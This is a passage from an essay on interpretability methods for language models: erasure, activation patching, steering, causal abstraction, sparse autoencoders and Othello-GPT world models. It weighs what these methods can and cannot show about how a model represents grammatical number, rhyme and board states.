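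In these tests BERT could see the word it had to predict, which explains the 94%. When the word was hidden, as it is in most of BERT's training, erasing information about the 12 parts of speech lowered accuracy from 57% to 33%, and erasing information about where phrases start lowered it by less than one point.

### Where BERT keeps grammatical number

Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) applied the same method to subject-verb agreement in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*. They hid the verb in sentences such as "The boy that holds the keys goes to the movies" and compared the probabilities that BERT gave to "goes" and "go". Erasing number from the subject in the early layers made BERT worse at predicting the correct form, as the use condition requires.

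Lasri and colleagues also found that BERT encodes number differently for nouns and verbs. Erasing the verbs' number directions from the subject did not harm the model's performance, and neither did erasing the nouns' directions at the position of the hidden verb. This helps to rule out general damage as the explanation for the harm done by erasing the matching directions. A linear probe trained on nouns and verbs together predicted number almost perfectly for both, but erasing the directions that such probes found had little effect at the hidden verb. A probe's accuracy can therefore wrongly suggest that BERT has one shared representation of number.

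The layers at which erasure does harm show roughly when the information moves. Erasing number from the subject was harmful only up to the eighth of BERT's twelve layers, and erasing it at the hidden verb was harmful only after the ninth, so the verb's position must have received most of what it needed by then. When Lasri and colleagues blocked attention from the verb to the subject, accuracy fell by only about 10 points, but it fell by up to 40 when they stopped every word from attending to the subject. Much of the information therefore reaches the verb through other words in the sentence.

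If erasing directions associated with number changes a model's behaviour, that is evidence that the model uses something along those directions. It may not be number alone, since erasure can also remove anything correlated with number. A lack of change is also hard to interpret if later layers can recover number from elsewhere, or if the model encodes it in a way that linear probes miss.

### Copying activations from another input

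Activation patching replaces some of a model's activations with their values from another input. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, explain it with two prompts. A model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" and "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin". The experimenter saves the activations from the first prompt, then runs the second and replaces one component's activations with the saved ones. If the model now answers "Paris", that component carries information that helps determine the answer. Repeating this for each component shows which parts of the network matter for the answer, and at what stage.

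Patching has an advantage over erasure because it inserts values the model produced for a real sentence. The experimenter also predicts a particular new output, so worse performance alone doesn't confirm the hypothesis.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared patching with probing in a study of rhyme. They asked models to complete couplets such as:

She felt a sudden sense of fright,
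and hoped that dawn would end the night.

To rhyme with "fright", a model could choose "night" at the line break and write a line that leads up to it, or it could look back at "fright" when it needs a rhyme. Ma and Rui trained linear probes on the activations at the line break, and the probes predicted the rhyming word well in the largest models of the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. But in ordinary text, probes trained to predict a word eight tokens ahead did no better than a guess based on word frequencies. The probes therefore seemed to show that all three models plan their rhymes.

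Patching gave a different answer. Ma and Rui replaced the activations at the line break with ones from a couplet that had a different rhyme, and checked whether the second line switched to that rhyme:

- In Gemma-3-27B, it did so up to 63% of the time. Up to about layer 30 of this model, patching the last word of the first line had a strong effect. After that the effect moved to the line break.
- In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, patching the line break had almost no effect at any layer, although patching the last word worked throughout.

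Patching only the last word changed the rhyme even in late layers, by which time the line break should already have carried information about the original rhyme. When the two conflicted, the rhyme evidently followed the last word in these models. This is evidence against explaining the second result by saying that the models keep the rhyme in both places and the unpatched copy makes up for the patched one.

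Ma and Rui traced most of the effect in Gemma to five attention heads. Patching any single head had no measurable effect, and patching the three that attended most to the rhyme word had almost none. When they patched all five, the second line took the new rhyme 46% of the time, and 57% when they isolated the path from the last word through these heads to the line break. Testing the heads only one at a time would have missed their combined effect.

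The true rate is uncertain because the 63% figure comes from only five pairs of prompts, whose individual rates ranged from 40% to 90%. But the difference from the other two models is much larger than this uncertainty. The result is a clear case, in full language models, of a probe finding information that the model doesn't appear to use at that position.

### Adding a direction

Steering replaces the activations x with x + λw, where w is a direction and λ is the strength. If the output changes as predicted, this shows that the direction can influence the output, but not that the model normally uses it to carry information. Suppose our small network had a third unit that was 0 for every sentence but had a weight of 2. Adding 2 to its activation would raise the probability of "are" from 12% to 88% in a singular sentence, even though the unit carries no information about any sentence.

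In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) asked when in training a direction that a probe can read also becomes one that can steer the model. Xun used a set of simple answering tasks to test six Pythia models, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points in their training. Probes could distinguish the relevant answers almost perfectly at every model size from the first point tested, after 1,000 training steps. But in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training stage, adding the probe's direction to the model's activations had no more effect than adding a random direction of the same length.

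Chance would produce about two exceptions in 48, so five are not many. In four of them, all early in training, the intervention pushed the model *away* from the right answer. The fifth, in the largest model at step 8,000, was the only significant improvement, and it had disappeared by the next point tested. None of the six models responded significantly at the end of training, so the study gives little evidence that these directions become causal at all. Xun's description of representations becoming readable before they become causal therefore overstates the result.

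The models may still have used the information. By the end of training, the largest model's own outputs distinguished right answers from wrong ones fairly well, so something inside the model must have caused that difference. More likely, the probes found the wrong direction for steering. A probe trained on h₂ in our small network would have the same problem, and the experiments on BERT show that a direction that works for verbs can be useless for nouns.

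Xun tested only one kind of intervention, on narrow tasks, and a replication on two models from another family found a similar but weaker pattern. The study is therefore good evidence that a readable direction won't necessarily steer a model, but much weaker evidence for a general law about how models develop.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

Erasure, patching and steering can show that a state matters without showing what computation it belongs to. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) starts from the observation that we already know all the low-level causal facts about a network, because we can calculate every activation from the ones before it. These facts don't help us understand the network, just as a list of the movements of every air molecule wouldn't help us understand a storm. We want a simpler algorithm that is still true of the network.

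To test a proposed algorithm, researchers match each of its variables to some part of the network, which may be a direction spread over many units. The algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network if changing any of these parts and translating the result into the algorithm's terms always gives the same answer as changing the matching variable in the algorithm.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and we think it adds the first two, stores their sum in a certain group of activations, and then adds the third. An interchange intervention tests this by copying those activations from the network's run on one problem, the source, into its run on another, the base. If the base is 1 + 2 + 3 and the source is 4 + 5 + 6, the network should add the 9 from the source to the 3 from the base and answer 12. This isn't the right answer to either problem, so a network is unlikely to give it by accident.

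Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. Here are five swaps with invented results:

| Base | Source | Algorithm's prediction | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 2 + 3 | 4 + 5 + 6 | 9 + 3 = 12 | 12 |
| 4 + 5 + 6 | 1 + 2 + 3 | 3 + 6 = 9 | 9 |
| 2 + 2 + 5 | 3 + 4 + 1 | 7 + 5 = 12 | 12 |
| 7 + 1 + 2 | 2 + 3 + 9 | 5 + 2 = 7 | 7 |
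| 3 + 3 + 4 | 5 + 1 + 8 | 6 + 4 = 10 | 14 |

The network matches the prediction in four of the five swaps, so the accuracy is 80%. We can use the same swaps to test a rival hypothesis, that these activations store the sum of all three numbers. If that were true, the network should output the source's full total every time: 15, 6, 8, 14 and 14. Only the last of these matches its actual output, so the rival hypothesis has an accuracy of 20%. The failed swap is still worth investigating, since it suggests that the activations sometimes carry the third number as well.

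A score also depends on which swaps the researchers choose. If the base and source both begin with numbers that add up to 6, the algorithm predicts no change, and a network would pass even if the swapped activations did nothing. In a test of subject-verb agreement where half the swaps are between two singular subjects or two plural ones, activations that had no effect would still score 50%.

Geiger and colleagues use accuracy on these swaps to measure how closely an algorithm approximates a network, and show that erasure, patching and steering fit into the same framework. High accuracy means less if researchers can match the algorithm's variables to the network's activations however they like, because some proofs show that causal abstraction then becomes trivial.

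### Following a chain of variables

Fodor and Pylyshyn doubted that a neural network could be systematic without implementing a symbolic architecture. Symbolic systems can easily bind a variable to a value and look the value up later. Ordinary computers do this by storing the value at an address in memory, but transformers have no component built for this.

In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a transformer from scratch to follow assignments in short programs. For example, in a program containing k = 2, j = k and w = j, the value of w is 2. Each program had 17 lines, including irrelevant assignments, and the answer could be up to four steps away. The transformer had 12 layers and 38 million parameters, but it was a toy model in the sense that it learned only these programs.

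Its accuracy rose in two jumps:

1. At first the network learned only that the answer is a digit, and was right about 12% of the time.
2. Accuracy then jumped to 56%. The network mostly gave the number on the first or second line, a shortcut that often works because long chains tend to start there.
3. Much later, accuracy rose above 99%, and eventually above 99.9% on programs that the network had not seen in training.

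To find out how the final network did this, Wu and colleagues changed the number at the start of a chain, recorded the resulting activations, and copied them into the original run one location at a time. If the network gave the new number, that location carried the value. In many programs the value moved along the chain. In the example, it would go from the "2" in the first assignment to the "k" in the second, the "j" in the third, and finally the question about w. Particular attention heads carried out the different steps.

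The network also still used its old shortcut. When the answer was on the first line and the chain had more than one step, the first layer usually moved the number straight to the end of the program. The general mechanism took over when the shortcut would have failed. The account of that mechanism is incomplete, because in four-step programs the researchers could follow the value only partway along the chain.

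This experiment counts against the claim that networks can't acquire variable binding unless someone builds it in. Fodor and Pylyshyn could reply that the network merely implements a symbolic system, but it would still have states that stand for the values of variables. A sceptic about language models could make the better objection that these programs required variable binding, while ordinary text may not. There is also some evidence from full language models. Millière and Buckner cite work by Feng and Steinhardt, who found that models mark which attribute belongs to which entity by adding matching vectors to both. In a text about where Alice and Bob live, Alice and her city would share one vector, and Bob and his city another.

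### Syllogisms and world knowledge

The philosopher Nicholas Shea distinguishes computations that depend on particular contents from ones that apply the same procedure whatever the content. A model that completes "Curiosity killed the" with "cat" may be relying on an association between those words. By contrast, a person can infer Q from P and "if P then Q" whatever P and Q are about. Millière and Buckner regard the variable-binding network as a clear case of the second kind of computation. They leave open whether it meets Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum's stricter standard for inference, which also requires representations structured like sentences and a logical rule for getting from one to the next.

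*Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (2024) looked for a content-independent mechanism in full, pre-trained language models. It examined syllogisms of the form "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are ...", where the right completion is C, and found evidence for three stages:

1. The model tends to repeat the first premise, which would give B.
2. Certain attention heads suppress B, the term that occurs in both premises.
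3. Other heads move the information that favours C to the end of the text, where the model makes its prediction.

The same mechanism was still necessary when statements about familiar things replaced the letters, which suggests that it doesn't depend on what the argument is about. But a critic could point out that suppressing a repeated term is a narrow trick that happens to give the right answer for syllogisms of this form, and that it falls short of a general grasp of logic.

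Millière and Buckner report, from a later version of this research, that world knowledge can also override the circuit. For example, the valid completion of "All whales are birds. All birds are reptiles. Therefore, all whales are ..." is "reptiles", but other parts of the model favour a true completion, such as "mammals". If their influence is stronger, the model gives an invalid answer even though it has a mechanism for producing the valid one. This would help to explain the content effects that Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues found in language models. It also means that a wrong answer to such a syllogism is poor evidence that a model has no content-independent procedure, and that finding the procedure doesn't tell us how often it determines the answer.

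### Testing for misrepresentation

Erasure and patching address the use condition, but a representation must also be capable of being wrong. Millière and Buckner describe how to test whether a model's error comes from a state that is wrong about something:

1. Find an error. Suppose the model continues "The key to the cabinets" with "are".
2. Apply a probe for the subject's number. If the model misrepresents the subject, the probe should classify the activations as plural.
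3. Shift the activations along the probe's direction until the probe classifies them as singular, leaving other information alone.
4. Let the model continue. If it now chooses "is", the wrong value probably caused the error.

In our small network, the test would show h₁ at +1 for a singular subject, with the probability of "are" at 88%. Setting h₁ to −1 would lower that to 12%. If h₁ had already been −1 when the network made the error, the network would have represented the subject correctly, and a later step must have caused the error. If h₁ was wrong but correcting it made no difference, the verb must depend on something else.

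The second step is essential because the fourth is easy to pass. Pushing the activations hard enough towards the singular may make the model produce "is" regardless of what caused the original error, so the correction should be no larger than the normal difference between activations for singular and plural subjects. It also helps to check that the correction doesn't disturb the model's other predictions.

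Researchers have carried out parts of this test. In 2018 Mario Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe to find activations associated with grammatical number in an older kind of language model, and changing those activations improved its subject-verb agreement, as Millière and Buckner report. In 2021 Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues instead altered BERT's activations to wrongly indicate whether a word was inside a relative clause, which affected its choice of verb as linguistic theory predicts. Creating an error on purpose shows that a false value in this state can lead to one, but not that the model's spontaneous errors have the same cause.

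Even a completely successful intervention would not show whether the state had misrepresented anything. Suppose the state usually matches the subject's number but takes its plural value after "The key to the cabinets". If its function is to track the subject, it has misrepresented a singular subject as plural. But its function may be to track the nearest noun, in which case it correctly represented "cabinets" as plural, and the model's mistake was using that information to choose the verb. Changing the state to its singular value would fix the sentence in both cases. Which description is right depends on what training selected the state for.

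## How much an intervention result proves

An interchange intervention on a network that adds three numbers tests both the hypothesis that the network first adds two of the numbers and stores their sum, and a hypothesis about which activations hold that sum. Researchers need to know which activations to swap but seldom do in advance, so they use a computer to search for a way of matching the sum to activations that makes the swaps succeed. A high score may then reflect what the network does or how much freedom the search had.

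### Any algorithm for any network

The usual search method, distributed alignment search, trains a function called an alignment map, which rewrites a layer's activations in new coordinates. The experimenter rewrites the activations from two runs, copies some coordinates from one to the other, converts the result back into activations and lets the network continue. Training adjusts the map until the network gives the answers the algorithm predicts. Most researchers allow only linear maps, which in effect rotate the axes, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be linear.

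Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that causal abstraction is trivial if the map may be as complex as one likes. Any algorithm that solves a task is then an abstraction of any network that solves it. The proof assumes that:

- one could list all the possible inputs one after another, as one can with texts;
- no two inputs produce the same activations at any layer;
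- at every layer, some activations would lead to each possible output;
- the network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own coordinate, in the right order, with at least one coordinate to spare in each layer;
- the network solves the task.

For example, suppose one layer of the network that adds three numbers has two coordinates, and we want to show that the first coordinate stores the sum of the first two numbers.

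1. Since every input has its own activations, the map can give each input an arbitrary code and write that code in both coordinates. Say 1 + 2 + 3 becomes (17, 17) and 4 + 5 + 6 becomes (42, 42).
2. Copying the first coordinate from the second problem into the first gives (42, 17), which no input produces.
3. This pair still identifies both problems, so we can work out what the algorithm predicts, which is 9 + 3 = 12.
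4. The map may convert (42, 17) back into any activations we like, so we choose some that make the network answer 12. There are enough of these for every possible swap to have its own.

The rival hypothesis that the first coordinate stores the sum of all three numbers predicts 15. It also gets a perfect score if we just change the map to one that converts (42, 17) into activations that lead to 15. The map resembles Blockhead because it stores the right response to every swap, worked out in advance.

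The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, transformers with random weights almost certainly meet the assumption about distinct activations. The assumption about outputs can fail in some language models, though this seems to be rare. The last assumption excludes networks that can't do the task, so the theorem doesn't cover most random networks. The theorem also doesn't show that training on a limited number of examples could find the required map, or that a map found this way would work on new inputs.

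### Perfect scores on random networks

Sutter and colleagues ran experiments on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the person giving something is named first or second. Changing this variable should make the model answer with the other name.

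Interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% in randomly initialised models of every size when the map was a small invertible neural network. These models couldn't do the task, but the usual reading of the score would imply that they all contained an algorithm for it.

The 410-million-parameter model began to do the task only after about 3,000 training steps. A map with eight layers was almost perfect from the start of training, while maps with one or two layers became perfect later. A linear map's accuracy roughly tracked the model's own and came close to perfect only in the fully trained model. A natural interpretation is that the map had to compute less as the model learned the task. Because the linear map followed the model's accuracy more closely than the most flexible maps did, Sutter and colleagues are inclined to think that the model encodes the variable linearly, but they say they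 can't justify this intuition formally. The linear map sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so even a linear map may have learned part of the task.

These tests used new sentences, but the names in them had appeared in the map's training data. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, it failed on the random network. On the trained network, the flexible map was still perfect and the linear map did reasonably well. The map for the random network had apparently relied on particular names.

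They also tested the method on small networks whose algorithm they knew. Consider these two ways of computing the same thing:

(A and B) or (B and C)

B and (A or C)

The two procedures always give the same answer, but they use different intermediate results. Sutter and colleagues trained one network to store the first procedure's intermediate results and another to store the second's. Linear maps identified the right procedure in both networks. Their accuracy was almost perfect for the right procedure and about 75% or 65% for the wrong one, depending on the network. Flexible maps scored almost perfectly for both procedures. However, the training had favoured linear maps by placing the intermediate results in separate units, where a linear map can easily find them.

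Flexible maps sometimes failed. In another task, a network had to compare two pairs of vectors, and one proposed algorithm stored a copy of the first vector. No map got more than about 50% for this algorithm, even though the theorem suggests that a suitable map exists. When Sutter and colleagues trained the flexible map on only 1,000 examples, it got over 99% of those examples right. The map could memorise a small set of swaps, but it probably couldn't learn the complicated function that the proof describes.

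Sutter and colleagues call the problem the non-linear representation dilemma. If researchers use only linear maps, they may miss information that a network encodes non-linearly. If they allow any map, the map itself can supply the algorithm. The first risk is real, since other researchers have found that some recurrent networks store sequences non-linearly. Some of the examples people cite are less troublesome. Language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, for instance, but a circle lies in a plane, which a linear map can isolate.

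### Two explanations for one network

According to Sutter and colleagues, Maxime Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that several algorithms can fit the same network, and that one algorithm can fit several parts of it. It isn't always a problem if several algorithms fit, because one may just be a more detailed description than another. For example, one algorithm for comparing two pairs of vectors stores whether the first pair matches, and another also stores whether the second pair matches. A network could fit both.

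Neither of the two ways of combining A, B and C is a more detailed version of the other, so if both fit equally well, the experiment hasn't shown which intermediate results the network uses. The network might compute both sets, or the map might have supplied one of them. Even a high score then wouldn't support the claim that the network represents "A or C".

### A pathway that is normally dormant

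Interventions can still mislead when the map is restricted to linear functions. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues showed in 2024 that swapping activations along a direction can change a model's behaviour through a parallel pathway, without controlling the feature the experimenter has in mind.

The small network that chooses between "is" and "are" can show how this happens. Its unit h₁ carries the subject's number and affects the verb, while h₂ carries the number but has no effect. Suppose we add a third unit, h₃, which has a strong effect on the verb but is 0 for every sentence:

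z = 2h₁ + 0h₂ + 4h₃.

We start with a singular sentence and copy in activations from a plural one. In the last row, we swap only the part of the activations that lies along the direction halfway between h₂ and h₃.

| What we copy | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | P("are") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1 | −1 | 0 | 12% |
| h₂ | −1 | +1 | 0 | 12% |
| h₃ | −1 | −1 | 0 | 12% |
| The direction between h₂ and h₃ | −1 | 0 | +1 | 88% |

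The two sentences differ along this direction only because of h₂, but moving along it also changes h₃, which then changes the verb. The same swap in reverse turns a plural verb into a singular one. The direction combines h₂, which the network does not use, with h₃, which is never active without the intervention, so the swaps only appear to show where the network stores grammatical number.

Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that such illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating an intervention, and that whether something counts as an illusion depends on how one defines a cause. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the criticism and the reply. The direction in our example fails the use condition because the network's *ordinary* processing doesn't depend on the information in it, even if we say that the direction causes the verb to change.

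Copying the two units separately would expose the mistake. Another warning sign is that h₃ ends up with a value that no sentence gives it. The proof by Sutter and colleagues relies on the same weakness, since it converts the pair (42, 17) into activations that no input produces. Researchers can therefore check whether the activations after a swap look like ones the network produces by itself. A legitimate swap can also create unusual activations, so they justify further tests but don't refute the hypothesis.

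### Sparse autoencoders

Distributed alignment search starts from a proposed algorithm. Researchers also use a method that looks for features without specifying them in advance. A single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, and one popular explanation, called superposition, is that the model represents more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to recover these directions. It approximates each activation vector x as

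x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ,

where the directions d stay the same for every input and nearly all the coefficients z are zero for any given one. Training rewards the autoencoder for reproducing x accurately with few active features. For example, an activation in Google's Gemma-2-2B model contains 2,304 numbers, and an autoencoder for it might have 73,728 features, of which about 160 are active at a time.

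Researchers find out what a feature responds to by looking at the passages that activate it most. There are too many features to check by hand, so a language model usually writes a description of each one. A model then uses the description to predict where the feature will be active, and the feature gets a high interpretability score if the predictions are accurate.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tried this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. In many settings, the interpretability scores were similar for trained and random models. The autoencoders also reproduced activations from both about equally well. The gap in interpretability narrowed as the models grew.

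As a further control, Heap and colleagues fed a trained model random noise in place of its word vectors, with new noise each time a word occurred. Interpretability scores then fell almost to chance, so they do measure something, but a random transformer has it too. This is likely because a random network still treats the same word in much the same way each time. An autoencoder can therefore find a feature that responds to the word "keys", and the description "the word *keys*" would be accurate without describing anything the model had learned.

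Heap and colleagues looked for this difference by using entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. A feature that responds only to "keys" has an entropy of zero, while one that responds equally to "keys", "dogs", "boys" and "cabinets" has an entropy of two bits and might be a feature for plural nouns. In the trained models, entropy rose from the earlier layers to the later ones. In the random models, it was generally lower and did not rise, so most of their features probably responded to one or a few tokens.

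High entropy alone doesn't show that a feature is abstract. Entropy was also high when the model received noise, because the features then responded to an arbitrary mixture of words. But a feature that both responds to many different words and has an accurate description is a better candidate for something the model learned than one that meets only one condition.

### Autoencoders with random parts

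One kind of baseline randomises the language model's weights, but Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised the autoencoder instead in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They began with artificial activations made from 3,200 known directions, so that they could check whether autoencoders found those directions. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, four types of autoencoder each accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the directions, mostly the most common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. An autoencoder can therefore reproduce activations fairly well using mostly the wrong features.

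For real activations nobody has a list of the true features. Korznikov and colleagues therefore compared ordinary autoencoders with versions in which part of the autoencoder stayed at or near its random starting values. These are the average results for one type of autoencoder on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B:

| Autoencoder | Variation explained | Classification with one feature | Causal editing |
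|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near random values | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random values | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Activation patterns fixed by random weights | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The classification test measures how well the single most informative feature identifies properties such as a review's sentiment, where guessing would score 0.50. Causal editing is an intervention in which the experimenter replaces some of the features for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", hoping that the model will now place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. The score averages success at changing the one fact and at preserving the others.

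Korznikov and colleagues overstate their result when they say that their baselines match fully trained autoencoders. No single baseline in their table matches the trained autoencoder on every test. Across their comparisons on two language models, the trained versions did significantly better in all 30 tests of variation explained, 21 of 30 classification tests and 20 of 30 editing tests.

The baseline that did best at editing also isn't very random, because training could turn its directions up to 37 degrees from their starting points. A direction that turns this far can have a cosine of about 0.6 with a feature that was at right angles to it at the start. That is a lot of room for learning in a space of 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions are nearly always close to right angles. The baseline with completely fixed directions is a cleaner test, and it was clearly worse at editing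 on this layer.

These objections don't justify the usual interpretation of the scores. Even with untrained directions, a single feature could classify texts almost as well as a trained one. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will match a given topic by chance. Editing benefits from a similar search, because the experimenters trained a selector to choose which features to swap. Part of the success may come from this freedom to choose, as with a flexible alignment map. Korznikov and colleagues criticise how people evaluate sparse autoencoders, but they don't conclude that the method itself is worthless.

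### Which safeguards help?

The proof no longer applies if the map's complexity is limited, but researchers need a reason for choosing a particular limit. A linear map is appropriate if the network encodes the feature linearly, which is part of what they are trying to find out. They can instead report how accuracy changes as the map becomes more complex. For Pythia, that comparison was more informative than any single score. It still doesn't show how complex a map can be before it performs computation that researchers attribute to the network, and they never settled the same question about probes.

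Some experiments avoid the problem raised by the theorem because they don't fit a map, which could itself contain the answer. To study variable binding, Wu, Geiger and Millière copied all the activations at a location from one run to another, and Ma and Rui did the same to study rhyme. But copying everything at a location doesn't show which part of the activations carried the value of the variable or the rhyme.

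Null models require fewer assumptions about encoding. If a method finds an algorithm in a network that can't do the task, its score is poor evidence of what a trained network does. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks for probes follow the same reasoning. The choice of null model matters, though. Heap and colleagues randomised some models in a way that preserved the typical size of the trained weights. The autoencoder scores for these models were closer to the trained model's scores than those for the model at the start of training. A comparison with the starting point alone would therefore have exaggerated the effect of learning. A higher score on the trained network than on the null model also shows only that training made a difference, not that the proposed algorithm is the right one, since a rival algorithm might pass the same test.

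Testing a map on new inputs is the most direct way to guard against memorised answers, and it doesn't require a theory of encoding. But the inputs have to be new in a relevant way. The maps for random networks still worked on new sentences with familiar names, and failed when the names were new. For grammatical number, one could train the map on sentences about keys and cabinets and test it on sentences about dogs and fences, or on sentences with a different structure.

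Agreement between methods is useful evidence only if the methods could fail for different reasons. Linear probes, the usual erasure methods and linear alignment maps all assume that features lie along directions, so they could all miss a feature that a network encoded in some other way. Similarly, several of the scores for sparse autoencoders can look good even when parts of the autoencoder are random. Copying whole activations, or correctly predicting which new sentences a model will get wrong, provides a more independent check.

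### Is this worse than in other sciences?

In every science, rival theories fit the same data. Infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of observations of a planet, but astronomers can still determine its orbit because they understand how a telescope works before they use it to test a theory, and because rival theories usually predict different results for some further observation. Researchers can adjust an unrestricted alignment map to fit the result they expect, as if astronomers could rebuild their telescope after each observation until the planet appeared where they expected it.

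If every algorithm that solves the task can get a perfect score, the likelihood ratio between any two of them is 1, so a perfect score is no evidence for one over the other. In that respect the problem is worse than ordinary underdetermination, where the evidence eliminates some theories but not others.

This becomes more like an ordinary scientific problem once researchers choose a limited family of maps in advance and test them on new inputs. They even have some advantages over other scientists, because they can repeat an experiment on an exact copy of the network, train another from a different random start, or build one with a known algorithm and check whether their method finds it. But they lack an independent theory of how networks encode information, which would help them interpret activations as optics helps astronomers interpret what they see through a telescope.

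Without such a theory, a successful intervention is stronger evidence than a failed one. If a linear swap of grammatical number works on new sentences, fails on random networks and leaves the activations looking normal, that is good evidence that the model uses this information to choose its verbs. If the swap fails on the trained model, the model may not represent number at that layer, or may represent it in a form that no linear map can isolate.

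## World models: where the kinds of evidence agree and clash

Probes and interventions are easier to interpret when researchers know exactly what a network would have to represent, so many researchers study networks trained on board games or planetary orbits. They train a network only on lists of moves or positions, then ask whether it has formed a *world model*, an internal structure that mirrors the relations in the domain and that the network's success there depends on.

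### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves therefore shows which squares have discs, but not what colour those discs are now.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to continue such lists. Each playable square was a token, and the network received no information about the rules or which squares were neighbours. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, one version's top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. A version trained on about 140,000 championship games made illegal predictions 5%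 of the time.

To test for memorisation, Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it, a quarter of all possible games. A network trained on the rest still made illegal predictions 0.02% of the time. They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The table shows the lowest error rate that each type of probe reached in any layer.

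| Network | Linear probe | Non-linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

In the last five layers of the network trained on random games, the non-linear probe's error rate was between 1.7% and 4.6%. The same kind of probe did badly on the untrained network, with its random weights, so the probe was not just working out the board from the moves by itself.

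To test whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues changed its activations in small steps until the probe gave a different colour for one square. They repeated this in each later layer, since a later layer could otherwise restore the original colour. If the network used the board to choose its moves, its predictions should have matched the legal moves on the altered board. They counted as errors any illegal moves among its top predictions and any legal moves missing from them. The average was 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. On boards that no legal game could reach, the average was 0.06, compared with 2.59.

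A flexible intervention method can produce the result that researchers are looking for, as the proof about alignment maps showed. That is less of a concern here because the probe was trained only to read the board, without using the moves that should follow from an altered board. The unreachable boards also make it hard to explain the result as the edits retrieving memorised games.

### The wrong concept

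Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board non-linearly. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that a linear probe was over 99% accurate in the later layers of the same network when it classified discs as "mine" or "yours", relative to the current player, instead of black or white.

We can see why this matters by imagining a unit that is +1 when the disc on a certain square belongs to the current player and −1 when it belongs to the opponent:

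| Current player | Disc | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | +1 |
| Black | White | −1 |
| White | Black | −1 |
| White | White | +1 |

The unit's average is zero for black discs and zero for white discs, so a linear probe can't use it to tell the colours apart. A non-linear probe can, by combining the unit with information about whose turn it is. The original linear probes' error rates fit this explanation. About 47% of squares had discs, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would be wrong about 24% of the time.

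Nanda and colleagues also found a much simpler way to edit the network's representation of the board. To turn an opponent's disc into the current player's, they added the direction for "mine" to the activations in each layer. This left an average of 0.10 errors, about the same as the more complicated method. The agreement between the two methods strengthens the case that the network uses this representation.

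The first linear probes failed because they tested the wrong concept. From those results alone, a researcher might have concluded that the network represented the board only crudely. Nanda and colleagues warn against projecting our preconceptions onto a model, and give the example of a network that computes gravity from the *square* of the distance between two objects. We could call this a non-linear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance. A failed linear probe for one feature is therefore weak evidence about closely related features.

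### A board made of many small rules

Othello-GPT has eight layers, and a game of Othello can last 60 moves, so the model can't track the game in a single pass by updating the board after every move. It has to work out much of the board in parallel.

Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, describe a unit that earlier research found to follow a local rule. If the opponent has just played on A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the unit marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. This rule alone would sometimes be wrong, because whether discs change colour also depends on what is at the other end of the line. Other units presumably correct some of its mistakes.

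Singh and colleagues looked for such rules automatically by fitting small decision trees, which predict a unit's activation from a few yes-or-no questions about the board. In the sixth of the network's eight layers, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of 2,048 units. They then switched off the units that seemed to recognise when a particular line of discs made a move legal. For squares outside the centre, the move's probability fell to less than a tenth of its original value in 34% of the positions where that line made it legal, but in only 8% of those where a different line did. The rules therefore describe something the network uses, though the limited effect suggests other mechanisms also contribute.

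A network could use a "bag of heuristics" like this and still represent the board, although some researchers contrast such a bag with a world model. Many of these rules help the network to work out the board or to choose moves from it. They are evidence against the network computing everything with one compact procedure. Othello's own rules are also local, since a move is legal if any one of a few lines through the square meets the condition. A collection of such rules would therefore determine the legal moves perfectly, but only if it were complete.

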